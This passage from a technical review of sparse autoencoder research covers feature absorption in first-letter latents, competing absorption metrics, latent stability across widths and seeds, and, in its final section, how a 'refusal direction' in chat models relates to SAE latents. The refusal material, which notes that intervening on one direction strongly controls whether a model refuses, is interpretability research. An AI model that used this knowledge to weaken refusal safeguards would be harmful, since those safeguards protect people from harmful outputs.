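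The latent for each letter is the one whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with that letter's probe. Geometrically, the dictionaries contain first-letter latents. In an appendix plot of the cosine similarity between every decoder direction and each letter's probe, one or two latents also stand out for most letters. The plot covers a layer-0 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105.

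The latents do worse as classifiers than this suggests. Their F1 scores vary widely between dictionaries, and no dictionary matches the probes. The type of error depends on L0. With a low L0, first-letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall, so most of the tokens they fire on start with the right letter, but they miss many others that do. With a high L0, they catch most of the right tokens but also fire on many wrong ones. Raising the activation threshold can remove some of the wrong tokens, but no threshold can recover tokens on which a latent doesn't fire.

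Mean F1 is highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in layers 13–25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differs between letters. The lowest L0 gives the best F1 for a rare letter such as Z, while the best L0 for other letters is around 30–50.

### The missing word "short"

Chanin and colleagues examine one such failure to fire in detail. In a layer-3 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, so its precision and recall must both be at least 0.68. Yet it doesn't fire on the token "short" with a space in front, although the probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which is active on variants of that one word, including "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

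The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe. This is about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, which must therefore be around 0.6. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the tokens that activate it. If their decoder directions have equal length, each latent's contribution along the probe direction is proportional to its activation times its cosine. Latent 1085 therefore contributes about as much of the S direction on "short" as latent 6510 does on its own tokens.

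Neither cosine is a good guide to what its latent does. Latent 6510 is a very clear match for the probe, yet its cosine of 0.6 leaves 64% of the probe's squared length unexplained. A search by cosine would not identify latent 1085 as an S latent, because its value of 0.12 is only slightly above the largest expected by chance in a dictionary of this size. In the toy models, the absorbing latent contained equal parts of parent and child, but in latent 1085 the rest of the vector is about eight times as long as the S component, presumably because the latent must also reconstruct the word's other properties.

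To find out whether the model uses this small component, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, which means setting a latent's activation to zero and observing how the output changes. They keep the rest of the activation as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then compare logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, and measure

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

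where $g_y$ is the logit of the correct capital letter and the sum runs over the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" changed $m$ by more than 6. No other latent had an effect anywhere near that, and the rest stayed well below 0.5. They then removed the probe direction from latent 1085 by projection and repeated the ablation. The large effect disappeared. A component that makes up 1.4% of the latent's squared length therefore accounts for nearly all of its influence on the answer.

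Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by editing the main latents. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen new letter to its average activation on tokens with that letter. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7–9, a substantial share of the model's probability moved to the new letter on average, but the answer changed completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption could explain the failures, because zeroing the main latent removes nothing if another latent supplies the letter. Dictionaries with 16,000 latents worked better than those with 65,000, and an L0 of 75–150 worked best, somewhat above the range that gave the best F1.

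### Capital and lower-case L

A latent can miss tokens because of splitting rather than absorption. In the layer-0 dictionary from the appendix plot, two latents align with the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". Each misses roughly the tokens that the other fires on, but this counts as splitting because a person can easily see that the latents divide the concept by case.

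Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with k-sparse probes. They fit a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and train an ordinary probe on those alone, for k from 1 to 15. If going from k to k + 1 raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. For L, F1 rises by about 0.08 between k = 1 and k = 2 and by less than 0.01 at each later step. For N, no step adds as much as 0.01. The 0.03 threshold separates these two patterns, as would any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05.

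The test works because each half of a split covers many tokens, while a latent such as 1085 adds only the variants of one word, which barely changes F1 over all words that start with S. Absorption is therefore hard to fix by adding latents to a classifier. Two latents cover most tokens that start with L, but recovering the absorbed ones could take a separate latent for each word. Splits become more common as L0 falls.

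*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same 0.03 test but treats a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. Without such a minimum, one could measure splits and absorption of a latent that never represented the letter.

### Counting absorbed tokens by ablation

To estimate how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" example into a procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter with k-sparse probes, including any splits.
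2. List the tokens that the logistic probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If a letter has more than 200 of these, draw 200 at random.
3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on each listed token, using integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids running the model separately for every latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0 in its effect on $m$.

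The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and judged that any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 would do about as well. The cosine threshold is a much weaker test, since roughly one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. They describe it mainly as a filter that saves computing. Most of the absorbing latents they find have cosines of 0.05–0.15. A cosine of 0.05 would prove little on its own, so the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation.

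The metric also works only in earlier layers, because it relies on ablation. At around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention copies the spelling information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. After that, changing the activation at the word has almost no effect on the answer, whatever the latents contain. Chanin and colleagues therefore report absorption rates only for layers 0–17, although they expect absorption in later layers too.

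They also think their absorption rates are too low. The metric misses a token if two or more latents share the absorbed direction, because no single latent then exceeds the others by the required margin. It also misses partial absorption, since it requires the main latents to be inactive. They accepted these omissions because they wanted to prove that absorption exists, and a few certain cases do that better than many doubtful ones.

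### Measuring projections instead

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, and replaced the ablation with a calculation that works in every layer. They had inspected some SAEs by hand and found that in most cases of absorption, the main latent still fired weakly, several latents shared the direction, or both. The original metric would have missed all these cases.

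Write $w$ for the letter's probe direction, scaled to length 1. The main latents together contribute

$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i(h)\, d_i \cdot w$$

along the probe, and $A$ is the same sum over the absorbing latents, which must each have a positive contribution. If the main latents supply less than the activation itself contains ($M < h \cdot w$), and the absorbing latents supply at least a set share of $h \cdot w$, the token's score is $A/(A+M)$. Otherwise it is zero. The final result is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

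In the toy example of partial absorption, the child latent supplied 0.78 of the parent's direction, so the projection score is 0.78. The original metric counts no absorption in this case because the main latent is active.

The new metric's strictness depends on its settings, and published accounts of these differ. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum share of 0, a minimum cosine of −1 and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so the metric applies no thresholds. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives a share of 0.4 and a cosine of 0.025, and also attributes these values to SAEBench. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even if they name the same benchmark.

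Without thresholds, the score would also count accidental overlaps. Suppose 59 latents are active and equally strong. The main latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe, and the other 58 point in random directions. About half of those 58 have a small positive cosine with the probe, and together they contribute about 0.48. The score excludes the negative contributions of the rest. The token would then score about 0.45 without any absorption, provided that the activation's total projection is slightly larger than the main latent's contribution, as it would be for about half the tokens. Real latents differ in strength and aren't random, so this is only a rough illustration, but it is a reason to distrust the absolute level of a score without thresholds.

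However, accidental overlaps would not easily explain the differences between dictionaries. In SAEBench, the score falls as L0 rises, whereas accidental overlaps would tend to raise it, because they should be more common when more latents are active.

### Width and L0

By the ablation metric, absorption becomes more common as the dictionary gets wider and as L0 gets lower. Both trends fit the toy models, since a wider dictionary has room for more single-word latents and a lower L0 increases the pressure to activate one fewer latent. Chanin and colleagues find no clear pattern across layers and large differences between letters. They also find absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so it isn't limited to Gemma Scope.

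L0 has a large effect on the absorption rate. Jakub Dvořák (2026) repeats the first-letter measurement on a layer-12 Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents in the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* The rate falls from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. The curve has the same shape as the one in SAEBench, but the rates are about a third of those for a comparable SAE there.

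Karvonen and colleagues compared widths more directly by training SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same data. They averaged over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Absorption got worse with width for every design, though only slightly for the nested Matryoshka SAEs. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, so the wider ones had less training per latent, which may explain some of the difference. The scores that rely on labelled concepts showed substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because it represents spelling less well.

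Raising L0 reduces absorption, but it also makes first-letter latents fire on more wrong words, so a dictionary with hardly any absorbed tokens can still contain poor classifiers. *C²R* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for a training penalty meant to discourage overlapping latents. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a stronger penalty always reduced absorption, but beyond a certain strength it also made reconstruction worse. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only near neighbours reduced absorption sharply but made reconstruction much worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) treats absorption as a diagnosis of one specific failure and leaves it out of an audit of general quality scores.

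### Capital letters and the dispute over the metrics

Spelling is an unusual concept, and a metric that works for it may not work for others, so Dvořák tried both kinds of metric on other properties. The absorption curve for the last letter of a word had the same shape as the curve for the first letter, with similar or higher rates at medium and high L0. Absorption is therefore not limited to first letters, but this result does not show whether it extends beyond spelling.

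Dvořák's main test was whether a word starts with a capital letter. A projection metric flagged a single dominant latent in 12% of the tokens that were candidates for absorption, compared with 3% for random directions and 53% for first letters. The ablation metric detected no absorption in any of the 727 candidate tokens on Gemma 2 2B or the 273 on Gemma 2 9B. He concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption relative to the ablation metric.

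Dvořák ruled out several simple explanations for the zero rate on capitalization. Gemma 2 9B answers the capitalization question correctly 91% of the time, so it can identify the property. The ablation metric also still works at the same layer and L0, where it gives a rate of 4.5% for first letters. When he made the first-letter task harder, until accuracy fell to about 90%, the rate was still between 1.7% and 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval for capitalization on the 9B model ends at about 1.1%, so the difference between the two concepts under ablation is unlikely to be due to chance.

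The evidence that the projection metric is wrong is weaker. About 16 of 130 tokens were positive, compared with about four for random directions, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly (7.7–19.1% and 1.4–8.1%). Dvořák also looked for a single dominant latent, at a dominance ratio of 3, whereas the SAEBench formula sums the contributions of any number of latents. His 12% therefore does not estimate the error in published SAEBench scores.

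A zero on the ablation metric also does not prove that there is no absorption. The metric requires a single latent to lead the others by a margin that Chanin and colleagues chose by looking at spelling prompts. If several latents jointly took over the direction for capital letters, the result would still be zero. Dvořák suggests that an SAE of this width spreads capitalization over several latents, as in hedging.

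Another of his results makes it hard to treat ablation as the correct answer. For first letters, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed at about 60%. A better prompt doesn't change the dictionary's weights, so the ablation rate partly measures how the model uses the information on a given task. That makes it the right measure for finding which latents drive an answer, but the projection is more relevant to whether a latent misses examples of a concept, although counting the misses directly would be better still.

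Dvořák's experiment supports the claim that the two metrics diverge outside spelling. It does not establish which is more accurate for capital letters, and he notes that it covers only one well-measured property, one family of models and one kind of SAE. Other properties he tried, such as common suffixes and words entirely in capitals, had only 9 to 33 tokens each.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. *HiPACE* (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether the dictionary contains a direction aligned with the parent, whether a child latent fires on a particular example, and whether firing misses some subset of the concept's members. It classes the metric of Chanin and colleagues as a measure of the third. A dictionary can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, the layer-3 dictionary contains a direction for S in latent 6510, but that latent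 does not fire on "short".

### Months of the year

Names of months are a better test of whether the problem extends beyond spelling, because they form a category of meaning. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found 77 latents in an SAE for Mistral 7B that fire on at least 20% of occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names.

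Their explanation differs from absorption. The activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order, and no single direction can describe a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a concept occupies $d$ dimensions and the SAE may use only $k < d$ latents for it at a time, the number of latents it needs grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

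as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, provided that the examples fill some region of directions in those dimensions. For a two-dimensional ring with one latent active at a time, halving the error at least doubles the number of latents in this bound. With two active latents, two fixed directions would be enough.

The mean difference for "is the name of a month" averages over the whole ring of months, so it keeps what the months have in common and discards their order. A latent that covers a few neighbouring months also encodes their position on the ring, which lowers its cosine with the mean difference, and it misses the other months. Both effects limit how well a single latent can match a supervised direction for the concept.

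Dalili and Mahdavi propose giving each unit of the dictionary several decoder directions instead of one. In Mistral 7B, one of these units retains the whole ring of months. In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, their dictionaries have lower absorption scores for families of related concepts than ordinary SAEs with the same budget, but reconstruct the activations less well. With such units, a concept corresponds to a small subspace, so a comparison with a probe has to measure how much of the probe's direction lies inside that subspace.

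## Dictionaries of different sizes and different random seeds

The latents an SAE learns depend on its width and on the random initialization of its weights. Picking the best-matching latent for a concept assumes that the concept has a latent and that another SAE trained on the same model would also have it, but either assumption may be wrong.

### Splitting and coverage

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer model and compared how they represented base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent that fired on all base64 text. The 4,096-latent dictionary had separate latents for letters, digits and strings that encode plain text, and the largest dictionary had many more. Latents for related contexts pointed in similar directions. They conjectured that the model uses many very specific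 directions in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers a whole cluster with one latent. If they are right, a small dictionary is a rough summary of a large one, and the best size for matching a supervised direction would depend on how broad the concept is.

Dictionary width also affects which concepts get a latent at all. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that rarer concepts needed wider dictionaries. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but in a dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. A researcher could still train a probe for a missing borough, but there would be no latent for that borough to compare it with.

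### Two GPT-2 dictionaries compared

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to measure how much of a wider dictionary is new and how much refines what a narrower one already had. The layer's activations have 768 dimensions, and the SAEs double in width from 768 to 98,304 latents. All eight used the same training text and sparsity penalty, and their L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

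Each latent in the dictionary of 1,536 was matched to the latent in the dictionary of 768 with the most similar decoder direction. Many latents had a close counterpart. In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both latents fired strongly on the same text and made the same next tokens more likely. But 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close match. For example, the nearest neighbours of a latent for the phrase "make sure" had cosines of only about 0.3 with it.

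Several latents in the narrower dictionary might combine to form the direction, so a low cosine alone doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks the information. Leask and colleagues therefore compared reconstruction errors. The narrower SAE's mean squared error rose from 2.70 on other tokens to 3.29 on tokens where the "make sure" latent fires. The wider SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Averages over all 657 latents showed a similar pattern.

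Their main method, stitching, tests this more directly. They copy a latent from the wider SAE into the narrower one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the latent adds something that was missing, the error falls, and they call it a novel latent. If the narrower SAE already covers that content, the reconstruction includes it twice and the error rises, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

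Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted them by cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, latents with a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. Between two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was 0.4. A cosine of 0.5 would therefore suggest that a latent is new in the GPT-2 dictionaries but redundant in the Gemma Scope ones.

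Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one reduced the error by almost 10%. The full difference between the two SAEs is about 18%, so roughly half of the improvement seems to come from new information. Leask and colleagues then replace old latents with their finer versions by linking every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapping each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduce the number of active latents, because the wider dictionary can describe the same content with fewer of them.

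Some of the groups are simple splits, where one latent becomes two more specific ones. In others, a latent from the larger dictionary resembles several latents from the smaller one, as if it combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe any object with two latents, such as blue and square. A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination, so a blue square needs only one.

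The example also shows what such combinations do to a match with a supervised direction. Suppose that all colours and shapes are equally common and independent, and that the six directions are at right angles. Write $b$, $r$ and $g$ for blue, red and green. The mean difference between blue objects and all others is

$$\Delta\mu = b - \tfrac{1}{2}(r + g),$$

whichever dictionary one trains. Its cosine with the narrow dictionary's latent for blue is 0.82. In the wide dictionary, the closest latents combine blue with a shape, so the cosine falls to 0.58, and each of them fires on only a third of the blue objects. The model's own representation of colour hasn't changed.

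### SAEs trained on decoder directions

To find out whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. When Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the nearest ones from a similar-sized ordinary SAE, and retraining the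 encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these parts leave a good deal of each latent unexplained. Some parts are also only loosely related to the latent's concept. For example, the latent for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities.

Still, the result is another reason to be cautious about cosines. The Einstein latent fires only on mentions of Einstein, but its direction includes a component for scientists, so a probe for scientists would probably have a positive cosine with it. The latent's capital-E component is similar to the S component in the latent for "short".

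### The same data with different seeds

Two SAEs with the same width and training data can still differ, because their weights start from random values that depend on a seed, and different starting weights can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

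Latents with the same index in the two SAEs have no special relation, so Paulo and Belrose first paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%.

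Adding seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents with no counterpart in another run. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that reaches zero, so some latents may be unique to their run no matter how many more SAEs one trains.

Some unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given only a description of this latent, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated it. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that second SAE could have missed the concept. On average, shared latents scored higher than unshared ones on the language model test.

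These results seem to contradict Leask and colleagues, who found that 94% of the latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Part of the difference comes from how they matched latents, since they compared only decoder directions. The type of SAE also matters. Their SAEs used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with this penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

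In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the share of common latents and the average cosine between partners both fell with wider dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason the SAEs differ, since a larger $k$ should reduce absorption but made them less alike.

Even a shared latent can match a supervised direction differently in two runs. The main latent for S in the previous section has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe, or an angle of 53 degrees. If its counterpart in the second run had a cosine of 0.7 with it, the two latents would be 46 degrees apart. The counterpart's angle with the probe could then be from about 7 to 99 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine between 0.99 and −0.15. If the two latents had a cosine of 0.99 instead, the counterpart's cosine with the probe would be between 0.48 and 0.71.

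Much of this research relies on Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Researchers therefore can't use the collection to measure how much the seed affects results, including those on first letters.

### Latents that reappear and latents that do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds to estimate how reliably each latent recurs. The SAEs used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 and had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had such a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

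About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. The share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80, consistent with the trend Paulo and Belrose found. SAEs with an L1 penalty had the largest share of stable latents (81% at an L0 of 62) but explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, against 89% for the TopK SAE with $k = 64$). JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, were in between, with 62% of latents stable and 3% unstable at an L0 of 58.

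The effect of width depended on the model. The table gives the share of stable latents in TopK SAEs of three widths.

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
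| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% |

In Gemma 2 2B, wider dictionaries were consistently less reproducible, but at layer 4 of the two smaller models they were more reproducible. Small differences in the table mean little, because the figure for layer 7 of GPT-2 is 45% there but 52% in the main experiment at the same width. The standard training budget was also only 1 billion tokens, which leaves fewer tokens per latent in a wider dictionary. In a separate test on GPT-2, longer training made more latents stable, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

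Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, and switching them off harmed reconstruction less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many. They also tended to respond to surface features of the text. Among automatic descriptions that predicted a latent's activations well, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. This is mildly encouraging for a search for concepts such as sentiment or refusal, which aren't about spelling, but it doesn't show that any particular concept has a stable latent.

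The directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but the part of the activation space they covered changed much less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable decoder directions also described the other SAEs' unstable directions well. They reproduced the effect in synthetic data with 32 dimensions and 100 true directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs still recovered much of the plane.

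A supervised direction that lies in such a plane would have a different best cosine with each seed. If an SAE covers the plane with two perpendicular latents whose rotation depends on the seed, the higher of the two absolute cosines ranges from 0.71 to 1 and averages 0.90. In a region of $m$ dimensions with $m$ perpendicular latents, the highest absolute cosine can be as low as $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.32 for ten dimensions. The supervised direction still lies entirely within the region in every run, so measuring how much of it falls inside the span of several latents, as with the months of the year, would give a more repeatable result.

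Researchers comparing seeds also have to choose among several measures of agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average best cosine, the fraction of latents with a best cosine above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count of shared latents. It takes absolute cosines, so two opposite directions count as a match, which would be wrong for a concept such as positive sentiment. It also excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine below 0.1.

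### Active latents and small changes of meaning

Even within a single trained dictionary, a small change in the input can alter which latents fire. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) expected that if latents stand for separate concepts, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate some new latents and leave those for "shovel" active. Their synthetic tests confirmed that a wide enough SAE can behave this way when the data are sums of independent directions.

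They then took 200 nouns and put each into the sentence "This is a …", first alone and then with one to five adjectives in front of it, and recorded which latents were active on the noun each time. Typically 20–60% of the latents active on the bare noun were no longer active once it had adjectives. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but the pattern was broadly similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

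Absorption could produce this effect, but Bolik and colleagues conclude that it can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. Among the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% had an encoder reading close to zero on the noun, so the adjective had not pushed them strongly negative. The SAE's cut-off may therefore be turning a gradual weakening into a switch from on to off.

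The result is only indirect evidence about concepts. The adjective comes before the noun, so it changes the model's activation on the noun, and some of the lost latents may have had little to do with shovels. For instance, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes in between. Bolik and colleagues also measure the whole set of active latents, not the best-matching latent for each noun. Even so, anyone who picks a latent using short, uniform prompts should check that it still fires in longer, more varied ones.

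### How width affects the best match

No published study seems to compare one supervised direction with the latents of increasingly wide dictionaries and report the highest cosine at each width. That cosine could fall as width increases, even though a wider dictionary offers more candidates, because ordinary SAEs of different widths come from separate training runs, and the wider one often replaces a broad latent with several specific ones. It cannot fall between successive levels of a single Matryoshka SAE, because each larger level keeps all the latents of the smaller one and adds more.

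The effect of a wider dictionary on the best cosine therefore depends on what the extra latents do. If the narrow dictionary had no latent for the concept, widening can raise the best cosine sharply, as it would for "make sure". If a broad latent splits, combines with others or changes under absorption, the match can worsen in cosine, recall or both. For a concept that forms a ring, such as the months, extra latents may only divide the ring more finely. Having more candidates raises the best cosine only slightly by itself. Among random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the expected largest cosine with a fixed direction rises from about 0.08 with 16,384 candidates to about 0.10 with a million.

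Tests of single latents as classifiers come closest to the missing curve. For each of eight labelled datasets, including the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text, Leask and colleagues chose the best single latent in each of their eight GPT-2 dictionaries. They describe the relationship between width and accuracy as "complex and dataset dependent", whereas earlier tests of SAEs on hypothesised concepts had generally favoured wider dictionaries.

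They also tested how well latents can remove a concept from a probe. For this they ranked the latents by

$$\Delta f_i\,(d_i \cdot w),$$

where $w$ is the weight vector of a probe for the concept. This is the latent's term in the sum for the mean difference, projected onto the probe, so it combines the activation rule with the cosine rule. They set up to 50 of the highest-ranked latents to zero and checked whether the probe for that concept got worse while probes for other concepts stayed accurate. On two datasets, the scores generally fell as the dictionaries got wider, though with exceptions. A wide dictionary may spread a concept over more latents than the test removes, or its latents may contain parts of other concepts.

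How an SAE computes its latent activations may matter more for detection than its width. The usual encoder's output depends on the length of the model's activation vector as well as its direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaces it with an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity. On eight SAEBench datasets, this raised the average accuracy of the best single latent from 0.667 to 0.808 or 0.813, depending on the variant, without changing reconstruction quality. Tripling the number of latents in the standard SAE at the same L0 mainly increased the proportion that never fired.

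That experiment also used three seeds for each type of SAE, and the standard SAE's average accuracy varied by only about 0.003. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the most reproducible latents of many runs, and it scored 0.673 on one-latent probing, compared with 0.656 for a standard SAE. Average detection can evidently be steady even though many individual latents don't reappear, perhaps because a different latent detects the same concept in each run. An average over many concepts could still hide large changes for any one of them.

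Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task. When a latent is being compared with a supervised direction, this extra choice can make the latent look better than it is. Someone who searches five dictionaries for the best latent should choose the dictionary and latent on one set of labelled examples and measure their performance on another. Repeating the search on dictionaries trained with new seeds would show whether the chosen latent is typical or was found by luck.

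## Refusing harmful requests

Refusal, unlike a word's first letter, depends on the whole request and on how developers trained the model. Chat models are language models trained further to answer users' messages and decline harmful ones. Their conversation format puts the same few marker tokens between every user message and the reply, so any difference in these tokens' activations between two requests must come from the earlier text. This makes the tokens a convenient place to look for refusal.

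The best-known refusal direction comes from Andy Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, taken at one layer and one token near the end of the prompt. They intervened on the activations and found that this one direction strongly influenced whether a model refused. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* applies the method to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It treats the presence of the direction as equivalent to refusing, so explaining a refusal means explaining how the direction arises.

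The labels used to find this direction record whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it. A latent could therefore match the direction because it fires on harmful content, just before a refusal, or on a topic that is more common in the harmful set. There may also be no matching latent if the SAE's training text contained too few harmful requests for one to form.

### Training an SAE on web text or on chats

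Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this last possibility in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model, using the Pile (a large collection of web and other text) for one and LmSys-Chat-1M (a million conversations with chatbots) for the other. Everything else was the same, including the number of latents (32,768), the number of training tokens (400 million) and the chat format they wrapped the text in.

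The two SAEs differed only moderately on the usual measures. On chats, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations with an L0 of 57, while the Pile SAE explained 75% with an L0 of 75. On Pile text, the chat SAE explained 74% of the variance and the Pile SAE explained 81%.

The refusal direction separated them much more clearly. Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and broke it down into latents with the identity for the mean difference. They then took the $k$ latents with the largest $|\Delta f_i|$ and fitted new coefficients to bring the sum of their decoder directions as close as possible to the refusal direction. For a single latent, the best fit leaves a relative squared error of

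$$1 - \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between its decoder direction and the refusal direction. For several latents the formula is the same, but $\theta$ is the angle to the nearest vector that they can form together.

The Pile SAE needed a combination of more than 32 latents to get closer to the refusal direction than a single latent from the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues chose those latents by activation difference rather than by fit, so a different 32 might have done better. But when every latent in both dictionaries was compared by cosine similarity with the refusal direction, the chat SAE's best match still scored much higher than any latent in the Pile SAE.

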